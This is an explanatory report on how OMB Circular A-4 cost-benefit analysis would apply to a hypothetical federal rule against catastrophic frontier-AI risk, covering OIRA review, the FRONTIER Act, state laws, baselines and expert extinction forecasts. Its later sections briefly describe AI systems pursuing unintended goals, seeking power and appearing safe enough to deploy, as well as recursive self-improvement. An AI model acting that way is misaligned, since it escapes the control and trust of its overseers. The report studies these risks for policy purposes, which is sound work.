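# Circular A-4 cost-benefit analysis of a federal rule on catastrophic risk from frontier AI

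## How federal rules are reviewed, and the rule used as an example

Circular A-4 is guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of their rules. An agency could probably use it to support a rule against catastrophes from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because the circular allows agencies to rely on benefits that they cannot fully express in money. The hard part would be showing how much of the risk the rule itself removes. Without evidence of that, the agency would have a weak case however many lives were at stake.

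Congress writes many statutes in general terms and leaves agencies to fill in the details by issuing rules (or regulations), which are legally binding. To check this power, presidents since Ronald Reagan in 1981 have required executive departments to estimate the costs and benefits of their largest rules and send the rules to the White House for review before publishing them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small branch of OMB, reviews the rules. For a large rule, it reads a regulatory impact analysis, in which the agency explains the need for the rule, its alternatives, and its costs and benefits.

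Economists developed these methods largely by studying harms with a long record. When the Environmental Protection Agency limits soot from power plants, it can use decades of health data to estimate how many deaths a given cut will prevent. Nobody has such data for AI catastrophes, since no AI system has yet caused deaths on the scale this rule addresses.

### From statute to lawsuit

A federal agency may regulate only what Congress has authorized by statute, and the statute often sets the procedure too. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that House members introduced in July, would provide both the authority and the procedure for rules on frontier AI. Under its July text, a new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for AI developers, following section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. Section 553 is the part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 under which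 agencies publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting a final one.

Once an agency has that authority, its staff draft the legal text, a preamble that explains it and, for the largest rules, the regulatory impact analysis. The agency sends all of this to OIRA before the public sees it. OIRA's staff test the analysis, circulate the draft to other departments and ask for changes. They have 90 days, which the director of OMB may extend once by up to 30, and the agency's head may ask for longer. OIRA can also return the draft with a letter of objections. Outsiders can follow some of this in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), which lists each draft with its stage and the date OIRA received it. On July 19, 2026, the list included an Agriculture Department proposal on biotechnology products that had been with OIRA since June 8.

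Once OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens it for comment, usually for about 60 days if the rule is large. AI companies could submit their own cost figures, and safety researchers could contest the agency's estimate of the risk. The agency has to address serious objections, since a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. The agency then revises the rule and the analysis and sends both to OIRA for a second review.

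The agency then publishes the final rule. A major rule normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days, and Congress can cancel it through a fast-track vote under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. A developer can also ask a federal court to set the rule aside, arguing that the agency went beyond its statute or reasoned badly. Nobody can sue merely because an agency departed from Circular A-4, which is an instruction within the executive branch. But if the agency relied on its regulatory impact analysis to justify the rule, the judges will review that analysis and treat its flaws as flaws in the rule.

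Review and comment alone take 240 days if OIRA uses its full 90 days twice and the comment period lasts 60, and the agency also needs time to write the draft and answer the comments. The FRONTIER Act would set 180-day deadlines for three rulemakings, starting when the bill becomes law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with rules due in 90 days. When a law requires an agency to act faster than normal review allows, the agency notifies OIRA and follows the review procedure as far as it can. This leaves less time for the analysis, though an agency estimating the probability of an event that has never happened would need more time than usual.

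### Executive Orders 12866 and 14215

The current review system rests on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. OIRA reviews every rule the order defines as "significant", including rules that raise new legal or policy questions, but agencies must do a full analysis only for the top class. A rule falls into that class if it has, in OIRA's wording, "an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more", or if it would materially harm the economy or one of its sectors, productivity, competition, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments. A rule that costs little can therefore still need a full analysis. The Biden administration raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and the Trump administration returned it to $100 million in 2025.

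Section 6(a)(3)(C) of the order requires the agency to assess costs, benefits and alternatives for rules in this class. In a notice asking for comments on a new version of Circular A-4, OMB (2023) described the circular as its guidance on this analysis.

Reagan's 1981 order allowed a rule only if its benefits would "outweigh" its costs. Clinton's order requires a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs, and it states that some costs and benefits are hard to quantify. The change in wording matters a good deal for AI because an agency can meet the newer standard without totaling every cost and benefit. The agency must still give reasons, so the change helps an agency with partial evidence more than one with none.

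For three decades, Executive Order 12866 did not require independent agencies to submit their rules to OIRA. These agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, have heads who traditionally had some protection from dismissal by the president. President Trump ended most of this exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215. In its *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), OMB told these agencies to send draft regulatory actions to OIRA before publishing them, unless the amended order explicitly exempts them. Executive Order 12866 has always covered Commerce, which is an executive department. The change would matter if Congress assigned AI regulation to an independent commission instead, because the commission would now have to submit the rule to OIRA.

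### Circular A-4 and its versions

Under Circular A-4 a regulatory impact analysis has three elements, and each of them raises its own difficulty for frontier AI.

The agency first explains why the rule is needed. It has to name the problem, often a market failure such as harm to people who never dealt with the company causing it, and explain why a federal rule should address the problem when developers, courts or the states might do so. Second, it compares its preferred rule with looser and stricter versions and with other kinds of measure, such as only requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. Third, it evaluates the costs and benefits of the rule and of the main alternatives. It puts what it can into dollars, quantifies what it can of the remainder, and describes the rest in words. It measures all of this against a no-action baseline, its best assessment of how the world would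 look without the rule.

The circular dates from September 2003. OMB proposed a thorough revision in April 2023 and issued the final text that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes the changes between the two. The final text raised the default discount rate for future costs and benefits from the draft's 1.7 percent to 2.0 percent, and it kept recommendations for a global perspective. It also kept distributional weighting, which lets an analyst count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. The discount rate and the global perspective would both have mattered for a rule meant to prevent human extinction, because most of the victims would live outside the United States and the losses would extend far into the future.

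On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which is better known for requiring agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. The order also directed OMB to revoke the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB does not appear to have revised the circular again by December 2026, so "Circular A-4" without a year means the 2003 version.

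Economists still argue for an update. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supported revision with some caveats, drawing on the comments he had given OMB as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft. A president can change the method without congressional approval, and a large rule can easily take two years, so an agency might begin its analysis under one version and have to finish it under another. A sensible agency would therefore want a case for its AI rule that holds under both.

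### Where federal action stands

No federal rule of the kind examined here appears to be in force as of December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were moving ahead "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. Under the framework in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the government early access to covered models. The order explicitly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes the line "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation"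 in its opening. OIRA works for the president, so its staff would review an AI rule today under that policy.

Anyone looking for such a rule has to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", though the change in terms has no effect on the economics. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, reports that Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to use the second term instead of the first. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations. Older rules will therefore keep the old term.

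The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill closest to the rule examined here. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would hold the emergency powers.

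Coverage depends on size. A frontier model is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. Heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those that over 36 months took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and the heaviest on "very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lays out what they would have to do:

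- Large developers publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, secure their model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the framework.
- Very large developers also retain a licensed verifier with continuing access to their records. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
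- The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents such a risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, the Secretary has to justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing, and defying it can cost $10 million per violation per day.

The bill also has its own cost-benefit test. Under the House of Representatives' July text, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Private verifiers would apply that test to a developer's safeguards, while Commerce would apply Circular A-4 to the rule as a whole. Both would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which is the hardest estimate in Commerce's analysis.

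The bill's text may change a good deal before anyone votes on it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) record, as of September, lists no action after the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. In November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. That text had not appeared by November 26, so the July bill was still the latest full version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require developers to disclose and audit any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors with people doing little of the work. Obernolte had not signed on to the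 changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then hold both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but a Republican president will still have the veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an outlook from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports support from both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

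It is also not settled that Commerce would write the rule. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down or shut down a system. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, from November 2026, would have Commerce write the regulations and the National Security Agency examine models before release for 30 days, extendable by another 30. The choice of agency determines who writes the regulatory impact analysis and what expertise they bring to it. It may also determine whether OIRA sees an analysis at all, because some rules issued on national security grounds are exempt from ordinary review.

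### The example rule and its severity tiers

The bill is still changing, so the calculations use a hypothetical Commerce Department rule with fixed terms. They assume that Congress has passed a statute giving Commerce the authority it needs. The rule applies to US developers of the largest models, roughly those above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. The table compares the rule's five parts with the July text of the bill.

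| | Example rule | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Large developers assess such capabilities under a published framework |
| Auditing | Developers hire an outside auditor | Large developers pay for a yearly audit; very large ones also retain a licensed verifier |
| Security | Developers secure model weights | Large developers cover weight security in their framework |
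| Incidents | Developers report incidents to Commerce | Developers report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary |
| Release | Commerce may delay a release | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |

The bill and the example rule differ most in the last row. Under the bill, Commerce could act only after finding a present or impending danger, and its order would lapse unless the Secretary renewed it. The example rule gives Commerce a broader power to delay a model's release while questions about it remain unresolved. This could bring larger benefits than the bill, because Commerce could prevent harm before the model is in public use, but also larger costs, because it could delay useful products that would have done no harm.

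Complying with the example rule costs developers $2 billion a year for testing, audits, security and reporting. This figure excludes forgone benefits (the value lost when a rule delays or prevents useful AI products and research), which need a separate estimate. The compliance cost is twenty times the $100 million threshold, so Commerce would clearly have to do a full analysis. It also exceeds the $1 billion threshold above which Circular A-4 calls for a formal uncertainty analysis, which uses probability distributions for costs and benefits instead of single figures.

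The benefits depend on how bad a catastrophe the rule might prevent, and here the example uses three severity tiers:

- **1,000 US deaths.** This is about a third of the toll of the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- **1 million US deaths.** The COVID-19 pandemic killed somewhat more Americans than this.
- **Human extinction.** Everyone dies, in the United States and elsewhere, and no later generations follow.

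Each tier sets only the size of the loss. The analysis uses separate inputs for the annual probability of a catastrophe of that size and for how much the rule lowers that probability. This separation is useful because people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about only one input. For example, a critic may accept that an AI-assisted attack could kill a thousand people but dispute the probability of extinction, regarding it as science fiction. Another critic may fear extinction but dispute the rule's estimated effect, doubting that audits would do anything to prevent it.

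Every number in the example, including the $2 billion cost and the tiers, is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate of what the FRONTIER Act would cost or a forecast of what AI will do. The tiers also leave out smaller disasters. The FRONTIER Act treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, but the example counts no benefit from preventing disasters with fewer than 1,000 deaths. A real regulatory impact analysis would count that benefit. Since smaller disasters may be more likely, leaving them out makes the example rule look somewhat worse than a real one would.

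## Why a federal rule is needed, and what would happen without one

Commerce would open its regulatory impact analysis by explaining why the rule is needed. Executive Order 12866 limits agencies to rules that a law requires, that help interpret a law, or that meet a "compelling public need", such as a material failure of private markets to protect health and safety. Circular A-4 discusses three categories of market failure, which EPA (2010) lists as externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction), market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. An agency can also point to a need other than market failure, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an FAQ for agencies.

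Some kinds of rule need stronger justification. The 2003 text of Circular A-4, which Dudley (2025) compares with the 2023 draft in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, includes a presumption against uniform quality standards where voluntary standards or disclosure to buyers would be enough. It also includes a presumption against controls on entry into production, unless they are indispensable to protect health and safety. The example rule's testing requirement looks much like a quality standard, and Commerce's power to delay a release looks like a control on entry. Commerce would therefore have to show that disclosure is too weak and that safety requires the power to delay.

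### The market-failure argument

The main argument is that AI developers can harm people who never dealt with them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that society needs guardrails to keep innovation from imposing excessive externalities on it. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the developer has collected a subscription fee, but the victims had no part in the sale and no chance to ask for a safer product. Telling buyers about the hazard would do little for these victims, which helps Commerce answer the presumption in favor of disclosure.

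Lawsuits can shift some of the cost of a catastrophe back to the developer, but only up to what the developer owns, and not at all after human extinction, when nobody would be left to sue. At the $14 million per death used in the calculations, 1,000 deaths are a loss of $14 billion, which the largest developers could pay, but a million deaths are a loss of $14 trillion, which none of them could pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a million deaths by 0.1 percentage points. The public would gain $14 billion a year in expected value, but the developer's expected liability would fall by at most $500 million a year. The developer would therefore lose at least $500 million a year by adopting the safeguard, even if courts worked perfectly.

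Competition makes this worse, because a developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Every developer might accept the delay if its rivals had to accept it too, but no company can bind the others, and competitors who agree to hold back products risk an antitrust case. A federal rule would remove this disadvantage against US rivals but not against foreign ones.

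Safety research is also partly a public good, meaning people can use it without paying for it and without using it up. If one developer works out how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon and publishes the method, its rivals get it for free, so companies will probably do too little of this research. But this argument supports government research funding at least as well as it supports the example rule.

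Finally, developers know far more about their models than anyone else. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees in its analysis of SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The employees wrote that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. But sometimes developers lack the information too. Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected without intensive testing. This supports a duty to test, because a disclosure law cannot bring out facts that nobody has looked for.

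### Developers' incentives and Dudley's objection

A critic could reply that developers already have strong reasons to be careful. Their executives know that a company whose model helped kill a thousand people would lose customers and staff and face years of litigation. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, says of regulation in general that if companies and consumers respond once they learn of a problem, the problem may not be systemic and may not need a rule.

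This reply is fairly strong for the 1,000-death tier, where the company would survive to pay damages and would want to avoid them. It is much weaker for a million deaths, because once the damages bankrupt the company, further deaths add nothing to its losses. Reputation also deters companies best when customers can trace the harm to a particular model, which may be hard after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

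Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, raises a more general objection in her comments on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, which were not about AI. She argues that agencies must identify the core systemic problem before they regulate, and she quotes 19 regulatory experts who wrote that rules that skip this step are likely to produce lower net benefits. She also warns that special interests press for rules that suit them. Anderljung and colleagues, who favor regulation, concede that rules can strengthen incumbents and that acting too early could lock in bad requirements.

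To answer this objection, Commerce would need evidence of how much developers actually do, because theory explains only why they might do too little. Useful evidence would include tests that developers skipped before a release, safeguards that outside testers broke easily, and incidents that companies did not disclose. Commerce would also have to separate the question of whether a rule is needed from whether it would work, because evidence that AI is dangerous does not show that audits make it safer. Under the 2023 draft's wording, which Dudley quotes with approval, an agency's analysis of need should not assume that the rule works.

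Dudley would also leave room for states to experiment, so that officials could compare results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which is effectively every major one. The comparison would therefore be poor, because the same few companies would be following all the laws at once, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. Dudley's case for deferring to states also covers only problems that do not raise interstate commerce issues, and a pandemic or a rogue AI system would be unlikely to stay within one state. The federal government therefore has a good case for acting, although the states may already have done part of the job.

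### What already binds developers

The no-action baseline has to cover the years in which the rule would operate. The Mercatus Center judges agencies by whether they have described the world without federal intervention "not just now but in the future". If Commerce began work in 2027 and took two years, the rule would start in 2029, after every dated requirement in the table had taken effect.

| Constraint | Start | Main duties of the largest developers | Outside audit |
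|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; send risk assessments to the state; report critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Disclose how they assess and manage risk; report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours | Yearly |
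| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Evaluate the largest general-purpose models, reduce their systemic risks, secure them and report serious incidents | No general duty |
| Company safety frameworks | Already in use | Keep whatever promises the company has made | Varies |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Maintain internal controls and a board committee | Yes, but voluntary |

The California, New York and Illinois laws closely resemble each other. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that all three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard. The laws still differ on some points, including the deadline for reporting a critical incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours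 in New York and Illinois.

California's law relies mainly on publicity. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its four main duties, all of which consist of publishing or reporting. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Before it passed, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Commerce could reasonably assume that some developers will comply poorly, and Circular A-4 lets an agency's baseline account for the degree of compliance with other rules.

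The EU AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. It covers models on the European market, but a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells in the United States, so those tests belong in an American baseline. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU law with the California and New York laws as measures under which developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

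The White House accord is legally the weakest of these constraints because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

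Developers already have some duty to assess risks, describe their security and report incidents, and from 2028 they will need an auditor. None of the three state laws lets officials hold back a model because it seems unsafe, so much of what the example federal rule would add is the power to delay releases. This is awkward for Commerce because that power is also the part of the rule most likely to block useful products.

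The state laws may also change. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom defended SB 53 partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". A federal statute could remove that reason. But Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress, and they report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026.

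### How an existing audit changes the federal account

An earlier Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 describes a version that required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law left audits out. If the baseline included only California law, Commerce could treat its whole audit requirement as new.

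The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the results. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

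Suppose audits under the example rule would cost developers $150 million a year, but $100 million of that would pay for work the Illinois auditors will do anyway. Commerce should count only the remaining $50 million as a cost of its rule. It must adjust the benefits in the same way. If the Illinois audits would already catch four out of five of the failures that a federal audit would catch, Commerce can count only the remaining fifth as a benefit of its rule. The example rule's cost of $2 billion a year already excludes what developers would spend without the rule.

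How much the two audits overlap depends on what the auditors check. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer met the law's framework and transparency duties, and examines its internal controls. A developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. If Commerce's auditors also tested the models for dangerous capabilities, that work, its cost and any benefit would all be new.

The Illinois act also lets state officials designate a federal rule whose audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated rule then counts as complying with the act, so it could avoid paying for two audits. But Commerce would still have to subtract the safety benefit of the state audit from that of the federal audit that replaced it, since replacing one audit with an identical one does not make anyone safer.

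### Whether voluntary commitments hold

A company can withdraw a promise on its own, whereas a law stays in force until somebody changes it. Commerce has to predict what developers would do over the next several years if no rule required them to keep their promises.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the competition argument predicts, because pausing now depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are.

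Anthropic dropped one commitment but kept its framework, which now relies on what the company calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. The episode shows that a developer can drop a burdensome promise under competition, but Commerce cannot estimate from one case how often developers in general will do so. State law would only partly prevent a repeat. Under the Illinois act, a developer must follow its own framework from 2028, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

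The assumption about what developers would do without the federal rule affects both its costs and its benefits. Suppose developers spend $300 million a year on tests they have promised to run, and the rule would require the same tests. If they would keep the promise anyway, the requirement adds no cost and prevents no harm. If they would otherwise halve their spending on the tests, the requirement costs $150 million a year, and Commerce can count any harm the restored tests prevent as a benefit. A rule that only makes current practice compulsory can therefore have benefits if that practice might otherwise lapse.

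An honest analysis has to make the same assumption about whether the promises hold when it counts costs as when it counts benefits. Commerce would be tempted to assume that they hold for costs and fail for benefits, because the rule would then look cheap and effective.

### When to use more than one baseline

Circular A-4 tells agencies to consider alternative baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly change the estimated costs and benefits. Both are true of the baseline for voluntary commitments on frontier AI. Commerce should probably run the analysis once assuming the commitments hold and once assuming they erode, with enacted state and EU laws in place both times. If Congress seemed likely to preempt the state laws, or the courts to strike them down, Commerce would need a third version without those laws.

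The baseline also depends on how the agency treats the statute behind the rule. A pre-statute baseline describes the world before Congress acted, while a post-statute baseline includes whatever the statute already requires. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) explains that the 2003 circular recommends a pre-statute baseline when much of a rule restates statutory requirements that may take effect without the rule. If the agency can separate out the parts where it has discretion, it may assess them against a post-statute baseline.

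The choice of baseline matters for AI because Congress may write the main duties itself. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, requires large developers to pay for a yearly audit. With a post-statute baseline, Commerce might leave out the audit and analyze only its own choices, such as what the auditor must examine. With a pre-statute baseline, it would count the parts of the audit that go beyond what Illinois requires. Dudley prefers the pre-statute baseline as the standard, partly because statutes nearly always leave agencies some discretion and partly because Congress can learn from the full figures and amend the law.

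If the federal statute overrode a stricter state law, the public would lose that law's protection. Under the pre-statute baseline, Commerce would also have to subtract this loss, which it might otherwise miss, from the benefits of federal action. The revised FRONTIER Act would mostly avoid this problem because it would override only weaker state laws.

Commerce also needs to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe separately for each baseline, because the risk is presumably higher if developers would drop their safeguards without a rule than if they would keep them.

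## Estimating the probability of catastrophe without the rule

The baseline probability is the yearly chance of a catastrophe in a given severity tier if Commerce does not issue the rule. With no past AI catastrophes to count, Commerce would have to rely on expert forecasts, models of how a catastrophe might unfold, near misses, and tests of AI capabilities. It would also have little earlier work to draw on. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) wrote that no public regulatory assessment had tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

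Circular A-4 describes expert judgment as a useful way to fill gaps in an uncertainty analysis. In 2006, EPA used the judgments of twelve experts on how much fine soot raises death rates. AI experts have less evidence to draw on, so their answers depend far more on whom the agency asks and how it words the question.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

The most careful estimates so far probably come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in dangers such as AI and nuclear war or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive written reasoning. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting each other's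 forecasts.

AI experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000 by 2100. Hadshar, in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 3 percent among only 29 AI experts and 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even after months of discussion.

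In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse without recovery) fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and the concerned group reasoned from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Commerce should not expect a public comment period to settle this kind of disagreement.

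Forecasters' track records give an agency no good statistical reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. A person's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk that person forecast. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They gave a 2.3 percent chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent.

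The estimates also depend on which experts take part. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human survival, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Experts willing to debate extinction for months may well be more worried about it than their colleagues are.

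A survey reaches more people but gets less thought from each. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 percent.

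Commerce could not enter that 10 percent directly in the extinction tier, because the question also covers people surviving without control over their future. The response rate of about 10 percent is another weakness. Korzekwa and co-authors, who reported the 2023 round of 2,778 researchers, found that most groups had responded at similar rates. But they could not check whether worry about AI affected response rates, because researchers cannot look up how worried people were if they never replied. According to Portfolio, employees of frontier developers are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less, so the bias could also run the other way for some respondents.

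Wording can change the answers greatly. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to the automation of every occupation until 2098. In a public survey linked to the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. A member of the institute's staff thought the response format would affect experts and superforecasters less. That is plausible, but the effect on them could still be a factor of a hundred. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the AI Impacts extinction question, while AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings.

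Probability estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers questioned 272 experts over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, so the implied probability is lower. The study also defines catastrophe very broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the highest single figure, 21.5 percent for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities. Commerce could not tell from that figure how many of the catastrophes the experts had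 in mind would involve deaths.

Forecasts also differ from the no-action baseline because they include the chance that governments will act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some participants expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a much larger one occurred. If a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of regulation that would halve the risk, and reports an overall risk of 3 percent, the implied risk without regulation is 4 percent. An agency that used 3 percent as its baseline would be counting part of the rule's benefit as already achieved.

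Commerce could avoid several of these problems by commissioning its own expert panel. It could ask separately about each severity tier under each of its baselines on voluntary commitments, specify the years covered, request answers in both percentages and odds, and tell participants to assume no new federal rule. The experts would still disagree, but they would all be estimating the quantity the analysis needs.

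### Models that multiply probabilities

A forecaster can give a number without giving reasons. A scenario model makes the reasons explicit by breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities, with each step conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for one route to disaster by 2070, in which AI systems seek power that their developers never meant them to have:

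| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers become able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking unintended power are much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy | 40% |
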